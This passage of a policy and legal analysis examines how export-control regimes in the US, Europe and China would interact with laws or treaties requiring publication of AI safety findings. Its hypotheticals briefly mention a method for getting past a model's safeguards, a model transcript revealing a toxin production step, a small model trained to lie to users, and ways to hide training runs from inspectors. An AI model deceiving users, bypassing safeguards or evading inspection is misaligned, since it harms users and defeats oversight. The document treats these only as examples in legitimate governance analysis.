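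*Announcement No. 48* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology, excludes technology that is already in the public domain through open-source releases, academic papers or other means. On October 16, 2026, the ministries proposed adding 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export controls. The public could comment until November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version.

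Several entries are close to AI safety research. In its published answers to reporters, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) gives AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code as an example of a technology it would prohibit exporting. It would restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. A thorough report on a model's hacking abilities could contain either technology.

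The draft would also prohibit exporting large models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the data most important to national security and the economy. According to *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026), the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model met any one of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. BIS used the same computation threshold in ECCN 4E091. Developers can calculate the first two for their own models, but they can't know in advance where a model will rank.

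Rong applies these conditions to current models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, but only ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so only it falls outside the exemption for public technology. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and its ranking would make it subject to export control if DeepSeek had not already posted the full weights. Publishing a model exempts it from control, as it does under the American rule.

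The draft is clearer than US law about remote access. The ministry says in its answers that using a restricted model through an API, a website or an app is not a technology export. Installing the model on servers abroad is an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic license. Under these rules, Anthropic's foreign customers would not have lost access in June on the theory that using a model exports it.

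### Open-source releases and registration

The ministry exempts technology that is already open source, but it counts a new open-source release of AI technology as an export. The release would get an automatic license, which the ministry says would let the technology leave the country almost as soon as the exporter reports it. Joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards would also get automatic licenses. The ministry doesn't explain which rules apply when a paper first makes a restricted technology public.

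An automatic license is a light burden, but the developer still has to tell the government first. Under the EAR, a company can post most technology online without telling anyone. Prior notice gives officials a chance to intervene, and they could later make the license less automatic without rewriting the exemption. Automatic licensing also probably would not help with a prohibited technology. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, said that companies could apply to export restricted technologies, but nobody could export prohibited ones.

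A temporary registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue does. Before exporting any of the 40 technologies, an exporter has to register the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. The duty applies in four situations:

- The exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
- It licenses the technology for use abroad.
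- The technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity.
- The ministry specifically asks for registration.

The condition about foreign control was probably prompted partly by the case of Manus, an AI agent company that started in China and moved to Singapore. According to Rong, Chinese authorities blocked Meta's purchase of the company in April 2026. In the Global Times article *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, said that updating the catalogue helps prevent other countries from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology.

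*What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and gone on to release models openly and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) and *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) rely on Yuyuan Tantian for the same news, so they don't confirm it independently. If the report is accurate, Chinese officials regard an open-source release as something to register, and they allowed at least two well-known companies to proceed within a week.

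Yuyuan Tantian also defends openness on safety grounds. It argues that testing a model costs far less than training one, so open weights let many more institutions reproduce safety problems and build tools to fix them. BIS gave similar reasons for exempting open weights in 2025.

China may not always let its AI models be released openly. Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to a July Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models now but is making clear that it can. That seems right, because a government that licenses every release can readily refuse one.

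| Question | US (EAR) | EU and Britain | China (2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is published information exempt? | Yes, except some encryption software and gun files | Yes | Yes |
| Is unpublished research exempt? | Yes, if meant for publication and free of restrictions | Only basic research, and not its software | No stated exemption |
| Does publishing listed technology need a license? | Generally no | Possibly | Automatic license for open-source releases; unclear for papers |
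| Do companies benefit? | Yes | Yes, but product research rarely qualifies | Yes, for public technology |
| Does the list name unpublished model weights? | Not since November 2026 | Apparently not | It covers the core technology of the largest and most capable models |

### One paper under three laws

Suppose researchers at universities in Michigan, Delft and Hangzhou build an AI agent that finds unknown flaws in software and writes attack code to prove each flaw is real. They want to help AI developers measure how dangerous their models are. A private foundation pays for the work, and the team plans to publish a paper and all the code. Assume both the paper and the code contain details covered by the Wassenaar list's entries for intrusion software.

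While they are writing, the American can email drafts and code to both colleagues without a license. The fundamental research exclusion covers this material because the team intends to publish and has accepted no restrictions.

The Dutch researcher faces more restrictions. The project has a practical aim, so it probably doesn't qualify for the basic scientific research exemption, which wouldn't cover the code anyway. A standing EU authorization covers most exports to the United States and should cover the emails to Michigan, but sending the same email to Hangzhou could require an individual license. Wassenaar's exclusion for vulnerability disclosure would let the researcher report a flaw to the company that can fix it, but it wouldn't obviously cover sending a co-author the general method for writing attacks.

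The Chinese researcher is working on AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which would be a restricted technology. Swapping drafts doesn't clearly transfer ownership of the technology or license it, so the temporary registration duty may not apply yet. Once the new catalogue takes effect, sending the unpublished method to Michigan would probably need an export license, perhaps an automatic one for joint research. If the agent's attack code rewrites itself to avoid detection, the method might be in the prohibited category, for which no export license would be available.

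When the team is ready to publish, the American can post the paper and code without asking anyone. The Dutch researcher may need a license to do the same. The Chinese researcher would need to register the code or get an automatic license for it, and can't be sure what the rules require for the paper.

If the American author published the paper, the work would become public under all three laws, and all three authors could then discuss the published version with anyone. But publication wouldn't excuse an unlicensed email that the Dutch or Chinese author had sent months earlier. Any failed experiments and test data that the team left out would also stay controlled in Europe and, if they contained restricted technology, in China.

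### What a common rule would have to cover

An international rule that only exempted published information would change very little, because all these systems already do that. To help the team in the example, governments would have to exempt exchanging drafts and the act of publishing. The rule would need to cover code as well as text, and it couldn't be limited to "basic" research, because that would leave out most safety testing.

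Australia, a Wassenaar member, exempts more research than the notes do. When it tightened its export controls in 2024, it included an exception for fundamental research, both basic and applied, if the researchers intend to make the results public and no security restrictions apply. Other members could adopt similar exceptions on their own, which would be quicker than amending the notes, because an amendment needs the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia.

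None of this would bind China, where the ministries would have to amend the catalogue or issue guidance on first publication. They have some room to do so. The commerce ministry already promises easier exports for technology sharing and joint rule-making among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. It could treat safety findings the same way, but a preference limited to members would not help a Chinese researcher with co-authors in non-member countries.

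## What do existing treaties and transparency laws require to be published?

Few laws require researchers to release anything, and no treaty in force obliges a government or a company to publish AI safety findings. The closest is a European human rights convention on AI, which has not taken effect and would leave most decisions about publication to each country. Developers who must publish safety information do so under state or EU law.

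### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention takes effect roughly three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and one ratification, by the EU. Even if four more signatories had ratified that month, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027.

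The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence would require little publication. Article 8 requires each party to adopt "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context, but doesn't specify who must disclose what. Other articles require parties to ensure that risks are documented and that authorized bodies receive relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights. People affected by such a system should receive the information "where appropriate and applicable." A developer could comply with rules like these without publishing any test results.

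The convention's exceptions cover much of what safety researchers study. The convention does not apply to national defense, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exception would normally cover a laboratory that checks an unreleased model for information about toxins.

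One duty still applies despite that exception. Under Article 25, governments must exchange "relevant and useful information" about AI's significant effects on rights and democracy, including risks that have arisen in research. They would have to share this information with each other, not with the public, and only "as appropriate," so a government whose export law restricted a finding could argue that sending it abroad wasn't appropriate.

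Each party also chooses whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures." The EU has declared that it will rely on its AI Act, so the convention would probably add nothing to what developers must already publish there.

### The UN and the safety institutes

The United Nations can ask for AI findings but cannot demand them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments on AI. The panel summarizes existing research on non-military AI, and nobody has to give it unpublished results.

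Government AI safety institutes cooperate through an international network that nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024. The members have tested models together and published some of the results, but their founding statement is not a treaty.

Leading AI developers also promised voluntarily, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to be open about how they manage severe risks. They made exceptions for disclosures that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The promise has no enforcement mechanism.

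### Openness in Antarctica and space

Two Cold War treaties require scientific openness. Under Article III of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, "scientific observations and results from Antarctica shall be exchanged and made freely available." In Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, countries that conduct activities in space agree to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists of the "nature, conduct, locations and results" of those activities.

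Both duties apply only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable." "Greatest extent" sets a high standard, so a government can't refuse merely because disclosure would be inconvenient. But each government initially decides what is practicable, and neither treaty has an inspector who can demand the missing data. A government could argue that it isn't practicable to release information its own law restricts.

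Practice in space suggests that the qualifier lets governments withhold a lot. Governments have registered spy satellites with only vague descriptions of their purpose, and other countries have generally tolerated this. Openness has been easier in Antarctica, where the treaty bans military activity and most results have little commercial value. AI safety research is more like space research, because the same laboratory may have commercial secrets, military customers and findings that everyone needs.

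The duties also fall on governments. If a private company launches a satellite, its government is responsible for supervising the company and would need domestic law to make it disclose anything. An AI treaty would probably work the same way.

### The promise of exchange in the weapons treaties

The main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons ban or restrict the weapons, but their parties also agree to share peaceful technology. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention contains nearly the same commitment for biology.

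The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention go further in Article XI, where they promise exchange and also agree not to maintain restrictions among themselves that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention" and would impede peaceful trade or knowledge in chemistry. They must also review their national trade rules to make them consistent with the convention.

Groups of supplier countries nevertheless coordinate export controls on the same technologies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The Australia Group, which coordinates chemical and biological controls, began in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with Western supplies. Governments have argued ever since about whether these controls break the promises in the treaties.

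Iran and many other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, argue that countries that gave up the weapons are entitled to the technology unless the treaty's own procedures show that they have cheated. In their view, a self-selected club such as the Australia Group has no right to add conditions. They can also point to 1992, when countries were finishing the chemical treaty and Australia Group members promised to review their controls with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied, but the controls remain. In 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, objecting to "undue restrictions" on peaceful exports to developing countries. The United States and most of its allies voted against it.

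The suppliers reply that the same treaties require them to be careful. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids transferring weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" or helping a country make them, and they argue that a government can't honor that ban without checking who is buying. The Non-Proliferation Treaty protects peaceful nuclear work only if that work complies with the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring weapons. On this reading, governments can "facilitate" exchange without approving every sale. Suppliers also argue that licensing increases trade, because companies sell more willingly when someone has vetted the customer.

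The suppliers have the better argument about licensing in general, because a government that asks questions before approving a sale is still facilitating exchange. A blanket refusal to supply a country that has complied with the treaty is much harder to defend, especially under the chemical treaty's more specific wording. The dispute is also partly about who makes the rules. India criticized the supplier groups for decades, then joined one of them, the Australia Group, in 2018.

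The disagreement helped prevent the Biological Weapons Convention from getting an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created one, partly because it thought the draft could weaken export controls, and the convention still has none. An AI treaty that promised the "fullest possible exchange" of safety information without mentioning export controls would risk the same disagreement.

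The argument could arise within a single safety report. The design of a filter that blocks answers about making toxins is peaceful information that Article X favors sharing, but the blocked answers could help someone make weapons that the convention bans.

### Publishing, exchanging and reporting in confidence

A treaty that called for "sharing" safety findings could mean three different things:

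- **Publishing to the world.** Anyone can read the finding, as with the results of space activities under the Outer Space Treaty.
- **Exchanging among parties.** Governments give information to each other, as the weapons treaties promise. They can do this through training courses or private meetings, and the public may never see any of it.
- **Reporting to an inspectorate.** A government gives details to an international body that must keep them confidential. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has to protect commercial secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar system with its own annex on confidentiality.

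Under the EAR, an exchange among 100 governments does not count as publishing, however many officials read the report, and neither does a confidential filing with an international agency. Either may therefore need a license if it includes controlled technology. (The next section considers whether license exceptions for inspectorates would help.)

A treaty can combine these duties in stages. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must tell the World Health Organization about a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing the event. The WHO can then inform other governments in confidence and, in some circumstances, the public. A similar sequence would suit a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, with the companies learning of it before the public.

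### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest working example of a law requiring developers to publish AI safety information. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists what they must post online. The strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

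Each of these companies must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't require companies to publish transcripts or test questions. It excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in substantially similar form.

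A developer can redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or "to comply with any federal or state law." The last ground covers export law, which is federal, even though the statute doesn't mention it.

That ground for redaction is narrow, because a redaction has to be necessary and the EAR rarely make one necessary. A developer would have a stronger case under the ITAR, given the State Department's view that publishing technical data requires approval. A company that wanted to withhold instructions for making a toxin could more easily cite public safety or national security.

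Foreign export law isn't a listed ground for redaction. If Chinese or Dutch law prevented a developer from publishing a detail, the developer would have to justify the redaction under one of the listed grounds.

A developer that redacts something must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what it removed and why. This is sensible for accountability, but the removed details remain unpublished, so export controls can still apply to the version the developer keeps.

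SB 53 also requires confidential reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The largest companies must send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

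Martinez (2025) points out that the right to redact covers only published documents. She is concerned that developers may have signed agreements to protect other companies' secrets, but the gap could also affect controlled technology. The gap matters less for export law because filing a report with an office in the United States is not normally an export. The act lets officials share incident reports with other parts of the state government and with federal agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments.

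New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's publication duties and allows redaction on the same grounds, including compliance with federal law.

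New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. The new state office can consider adding publication requirements by regulation, so the public may eventually see more than summaries.

The New York office may pass reports to "other governmental entities," which aren't limited to American ones. The bill lets the office consider national security before sending a report, but doesn't mention the export license the office might need to send one to a foreign safety institute.

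Fines for failing to publish reach $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Neither law provides for prison, but export law does for willful violations. A company lawyer who thought the duty to publish conflicted with export law would therefore have a reason to redact.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act relies more on confidential disclosure. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which isn't a safety finding. They must also give technical documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and separate information to companies that build products on their models. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The act protects trade secrets and other confidential information but doesn't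 list foreign export law as a reason to withhold documents.

Margoni and King (2026) describe Article 53 as a tiered system and argue that an authority should be able to review claims of trade secrecy. Regulators could treat export control claims the same way by requiring developers to explain which rule prevents disclosure. This would discourage companies from using export law as an excuse. But an EU official can't give an American company a binding answer about US law.

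A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the act. Its transparency chapter only recommends making the technical documentation public, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The safety chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, calls for more publication.

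Under that chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, companies publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Export law isn't a separate ground for removing details from the public summary, but companies will seldom need such a ground for high-level test results.

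The company sends the AI Office its full model report, without redactions unless national security laws that bind the company require them. An American developer could reasonably argue that export controls count as national security laws, though the code doesn't define the term. The developer is more likely to need this clause than any redaction clause in California law, because the AI Office is a foreign government body. Sending it a report may require a license, even if the developer can freely file the same report in California.

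### Proposed treaties that would restrict research

Some proposals for an AI treaty would limit research instead of requiring openness. The best-developed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that published the paper on born secret rules discussed earlier. They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of AI training and prohibit research that moves toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

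*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reports that the draft separates "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, from "banned" research, which nobody could do. The likely targets include work on making general-purpose models more capable, and possibly AI chip design. Monitoring alone wouldn't stop a scientist from publishing controlled research. A ban would prevent publication mainly by preventing the experiments, although governments would also have to decide how to handle existing results.

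Much safety research, such as a study of how often a model lies, should be unaffected. But some findings would be hard to classify. Testers measuring a model's most dangerous abilities look for ways to improve its performance, and other developers could apply those methods to their own models.

A finding about the treaty's own weaknesses would be even harder to handle. If a researcher discovered how to hide a large training run from inspectors, the inspectors would need to know immediately, but publishing the method would help anyone who wanted to cheat. The work might also count as dangerous research under the draft's definition, because it threatens verification. Such a treaty would need a confidential way to report these findings and a clear rule that reporting them is not a violation.

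## Would a treaty duty to publish AI safety findings clash with export control law?

No treaty in force requires AI developers to publish safety findings, so the simplest way to look for conflicts with export law is to write such a clause and test it. Suppose the United States joins a treaty with these two paragraphs:

> 1. Each Party shall require developers within its jurisdiction to publish their safety findings, with the supporting methods and data, within 90 days of confirming them.
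> 2. If the Secretariat decides that publishing part of a finding would be dangerous, the developer shall withhold that part and send it to the Secretariat in confidence.

The Secretariat is the treaty's permanent staff, who come from many countries. The clause goes further than the disclosure laws in California and the EU, which mostly require developers to publish summaries.

The first paragraph would cause little trouble under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The second would cause much more, because the EAR restrict confidential reports to foreign bodies more tightly than material anyone can read.

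### Four findings

Imagine that a developer in Boston, with both American and foreign researchers, confirms four findings on the same day:

- A table of scores shows how often its newest model completed each step of several biology and hacking tests.
- A short report explains, in general terms, a way of getting past the model's safeguards.
- In a transcript, the model describes an unpublished step in producing a toxin on the Commerce Control List.
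- The developer has trained a small model to lie to its users and wants to release the weights. Safety researchers call this a "model organism", because they study it much as biologists study fruit flies.

| Finding | Before publication | At publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | No license, since they probably aren't technology | No license | Anyone can share them |
| Report on the safeguards | Usually no license | No license | Anyone can share it |
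| Toxin transcript | License needed for some foreign colleagues, unless the research exclusion applies | No license under the EAR; probably approval if the ITAR apply | The published text is outside the EAR, but anything left out stays controlled |
| Small model's weights | Usually no license, except for embargoed countries and restricted recipients | No license | Anyone can share them |

The developer can publish all four without a license under the EAR, so delays at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't cause it to miss the treaty deadline.

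The clause might even make it easier for a company to use the fundamental research exclusion. A company that keeps most of its work secret may have trouble showing that it intends to publish a finding, or that people ordinarily publish findings of that kind. If the law required it to publish every safety finding within 90 days, it could easily prove its intention, and publishing such findings would soon become ordinary practice.

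But the Secretariat's power to block publication could cancel that benefit, as a binding review board's power would. BIS lists the kinds of review that leave the exclusion intact, and review by an international body isn't among them. The developer wouldn't be free to publish while the Secretariat could object, though it could argue that the law imposed this restriction and that it never accepted it. A cautious developer would therefore treat any listed technology in a finding as controlled until the Secretariat had cleared the finding.

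This wouldn't affect the scores, which contain no instructions for making anything. It probably wouldn't affect the small model either, because the control list no longer names model weights. If the developer had built the small model from another company's unpublished weights, the exclusion wouldn't cover the original weights, and the contract between the companies might forbid the release anyway.

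The transcript is the dangerous finding, and the EAR wouldn't stop the developer from posting it online. The first paragraph of the clause would require the developer to post it, because it is part of the data behind the finding. A treaty with only that paragraph would fit US export law quite well, but it would be a terrible idea. So drafters need something like the second paragraph, even though it creates most of the legal difficulties.

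### Where the two would clash

The developer could still publish with a license, so it would have to choose between the treaty duty and export law only if officials refused one or took too long to grant it. Delay is a real possibility, since BIS can normally take as long to decide an application as the clause gives the developer to publish.

**Drafts for foreign reviewers.** The rule that lets authors send drafts abroad covers only material they intend to make public. If the developer expects the Secretariat to withhold the toxin step, it might need a license to send that step to a toxicologist in South Africa to check whether it would work.

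If the Secretariat orders the developer to withhold the step and send it in confidence, the developer may need an export license to do so, even though it could have posted the same page online without one.

Export law wouldn't help the Secretariat enforce its order, either. If the developer ignored the order and published the step, export controls would no longer apply to it. Congress would have to create a separate penalty, which would face the same First Amendment objections as any other ban on publishing.

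If the transcript described how to adapt the toxin for military use, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) might apply. The State Department says companies need approval to publish technical data, and few would publish without it. The conflict is sharper than under the EAR because the treaty would require publication that an agency considers illegal.

A company that tests its model with classified questions from a federal agency may produce classified results. No export license would allow the company to publish them; the government would have to declassify them first. Nuclear weapons designs would be even harder to release because the Atomic Energy Act restricts them.

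A letter to one company, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, wouldn't prevent the Boston developer from publishing its scores, but it could prevent the Secretariat's foreign staff from running the model to check them. It could also stop the developer's own foreign researchers from finishing the tests.

The Anthropic restrictions ended soon enough that a developer in the same position could still have met a 90-day deadline, but the rules don't guarantee that the next restriction will be as short.

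### Which law an American court would apply

Suppose BIS refuses a license for the confidential report. The developer sends the report anyway and argues in court that the treaty required it to. The developer would probably lose.

The Constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land", but courts enforce only some of them directly. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) explains that a self-executing provision works as federal law as soon as the treaty takes effect. A provision that isn't self-executing binds the United States internationally, but existing domestic law controls until Congress passes a law to implement the provision.

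The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens because the authorities hadn't told them they could contact their consulate. One of them, José Ernesto Medellín, was on death row in Texas. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with such rulings. The Supreme Court read this as a promise that the political branches would act later, not as an instruction to judges. President George W. Bush had told state courts to follow the international court's ruling, but the Supreme Court held that he couldn't turn the obligation into domestic law on his own.

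The specimen clause would probably need legislation too, because it tells each government to make rules for its developers. Using the word "shall" wouldn't change that. In 1829 the Supreme Court held that a promise in a treaty with Spain that certain land grants "shall be ratified" needed legislation. Four years later it looked at the Spanish text, which said the grants "shall remain ratified", and decided that no legislation was needed. Drafters who want a treaty to work without legislation therefore need to check the wording in every official language.

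The treaty's drafters could use a more direct sentence, such as "No export license is required to send a finding to the Secretariat." If a court found that sentence self-executing, it would have the same rank as a federal statute, and the more recent of the two would apply if they conflicted. A treaty ratified in 2028 would therefore prevail over the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and BIS's rules under that act. But Congress could override the treaty with a new export law in 2029.

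The Senate might not agree to direct wording. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators, who can attach a declaration that it is not self-executing. Some duties would also need legislation no matter how clearly the drafters wrote them. Mulligan notes that lower courts have said this of treaty provisions that create crimes, so prosecutors probably couldn't use the treaty alone to punish a developer for failing to publish.

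### Reading a statute to fit a treaty

Judges try to avoid conflicts between statutes and treaties. Under the Supreme Court's 1804 *Charming Betsy* decision, a court should not read a statute to violate international law if another reading is possible.

The rule can be powerful. In 1987 Congress banned the Palestine Liberation Organization from keeping an office in the United States. The organization had a mission to the UN in New York, and the United States had promised in its agreement with the UN not to obstruct such missions. A federal judge held in 1988 that the ban didn't cover the mission, because Congress hadn't clearly said it meant to override the agreement.

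A judge would have less room to interpret the rules in favor of the Boston developer and its confidential report, because the EAR plainly treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign organization as an export. The *Charming Betsy* rule could be more useful under the ITAR, because lawyers already disagree about whether publishing technical data needs approval. If a treaty required publication, a judge would have another reason to prefer the reading that allows it without approval.

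### Constitutional limits and weaker agreements

No international agreement outranks the Constitution. The Supreme Court has never held a treaty unconstitutional, but ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* says there is very little doubt that it would if a treaty clearly violated the Bill of Rights. The government couldn't use an AI treaty to suppress research papers that the First Amendment protects.

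The First Amendment could also conflict with the duty to publish, because it limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts are more willing to let the government require plain facts about a product than opinions on a disputed subject. A company would find it hard to object to publishing its test scores, but would have a better case against being made to publish its opinion on whether advanced AI is too dangerous to build.

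An AI agreement might never go to the Senate, since the United States makes most of its international commitments in other ways. An agreement that Congress approves through ordinary legislation has the same legal rank as a federal statute. An agreement that the president makes alone is weaker, especially on subjects that the Constitution assigns to Congress, such as foreign trade. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a president's agreement with Canada about potatoes, partly because the agreement conflicted with a statute. Export licensing is also a matter of foreign trade, so if the president alone made an AI agreement that conflicted with the 2018 act, a court would probably apply the act.

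A voluntary accord does not change the law, so a developer that sent export-controlled details abroad to keep a promise made at a summit could not use that promise as a defense.

The president could usually comply with the treaty even if it didn't outrank the export statutes. Congress has given BIS wide discretion over which exports need a license, so BIS could grant the developer's application or write an exception for treaty reports. The State Department could do much the same under the ITAR. Under *Medellin*, the president may carry out a treaty by any constitutional means. The administration could therefore end most of these conflicts if it wanted to.

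### What other governments could demand

A government can't use its own export law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (Trans-Lex, 1969) requires governments to perform their treaties in good faith. Under Article 27, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to do so.

The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention, but American courts and the executive branch treat much of it as customary law, which binds countries because they consistently follow it as a legal duty. However, a witness told the Senate in 2016 that senators think the convention departs from custom in important respects.

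Article 27 leaves room for one narrow defense. A government can sometimes escape a treaty if agreeing to it obviously violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may make treaties. An ordinary licensing regulation wouldn't qualify as such a rule.

If BIS refused the license and the Boston developer obeyed, the United States could be in breach of the treaty. The developer wouldn't be, because the clause binds only governments. Similarly, ASIL explains that if Congress overrode the treaty with a new statute, the statute would prevail in American law but the United States would still be in breach of the treaty.

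The other governments might be able to do little about it. They could protest, take the case to a tribunal if the treaty provided one, or perhaps stop publishing their own developers' findings. In *Medellin*, the only formal remedy against a country that ignored the ruling was an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

### Five ways to avoid the conflict

Treaty drafters and national governments could use several remedies, and would probably need more than one.

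| Remedy | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security exception | The treaty excuses a government from disclosing information that would harm its security | Governments could use it too freely |
| Implementing legislation | Congress exempts treaty publications and reports from licensing | Congress may act late, or repeal the law |
| General license | BIS lets developers share safety findings with approved recipients without applying each time | BIS could withdraw it, and it wouldn't cover the ITAR |
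| Exception for inspectors | BIS lets the Secretariat receive controlled technology | It wouldn't help developers warn each other |
| Graded disclosure | Developers publish the safe parts and restrict the dangerous ones | The restricted parts may still need a license |

Implementing legislation is the most complete remedy, since Congress could deal with the EAR, the ITAR and nuclear information in one act, but it could be slow. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Congress didn't pass the implementing act until October 1998. A government can avoid that gap by changing its law before it ratifies.

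A general license would be quicker, and BIS could issue one without a treaty. It would resemble the authorization OpenAI requested in 2025 for safety testing. It could also let the Boston developer warn a competitor in London about a flaw their models share, which an exception limited to the Secretariat wouldn't allow.

Graded disclosure fits the four findings well. The developer would publish the scores, the general report and the small model's weights within 90 days, and send the toxin step only to the Secretariat and a few specialists. To protect the research exclusion, the treaty should require the Secretariat to raise any objection quickly, perhaps within 14 days, and to identify the exact passage it wants withheld. The developer would then know it was free to publish everything else. But it would still need a lawful way to send the toxin step to the Secretariat.

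### A license exception for treaty inspectors

BIS already has an exception, GOV, for governments and certain international inspectors. Its text, in the eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, treats the nuclear and chemical inspectorates quite differently.

Companies can use the exception to send equipment and software to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's part of the exception doesn't cover technology, which in export control law means technical information. A company could send a monitoring camera and its software to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, but would need other legal authority to send a controlled explanation of a manufacturing process. An AI exception copied from this one would be nearly useless,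 because the Secretariat would mainly need information.

The rules are broader for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants. Companies can share controlled technology to train its inspectors, and technology relating to an inspection site. That includes what foreign inspectors see at an American plant and what the plant's employees tell them. A similar rule for AI could let inspectors read a developer's test logs, watch an evaluation and question the engineers.

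The OPCW exception also has limits worth copying. It requires strict protection of confidential business information, and it bars inspectors from taking samples collected in the United States out of the country. An AI treaty could similarly let inspectors run a powerful model at the developer's office without taking away a copy of its weights.

GOV has a more general route for international agreements. To use it, a company needs a contract with a US agency and the agency's written permission. This route wouldn't cover the toxin step, because it excludes items controlled for chemical or biological weapons reasons.

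Another part of the exception covers agencies of "cooperating" governments, a group that includes Singapore and Taiwan. A developer might be able to send some findings to a government AI institute in one of these countries without a license. But this part excludes cybersecurity items and much other sensitive technology. It covers a civil international organization only if all its members are cooperating governments. BIS cites the UN as an organization that doesn't qualify, and a Secretariat with worldwide membership wouldn't either.

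Reporting through a US agency looks more promising. A developer in Boston doesn't export anything by filing a report with an office in Washington. Under GOV, a US agency can send items abroad to carry out a program with an international organization, if the program is authorized by law and subject to the president's control by other means. The agency can't simply forward a private company's report, so it would have to assess the report and send it as part of its own work. The chemical treaty already uses a similar system, in which American companies file declarations with BIS and the US government passes the required information to the OPCW.

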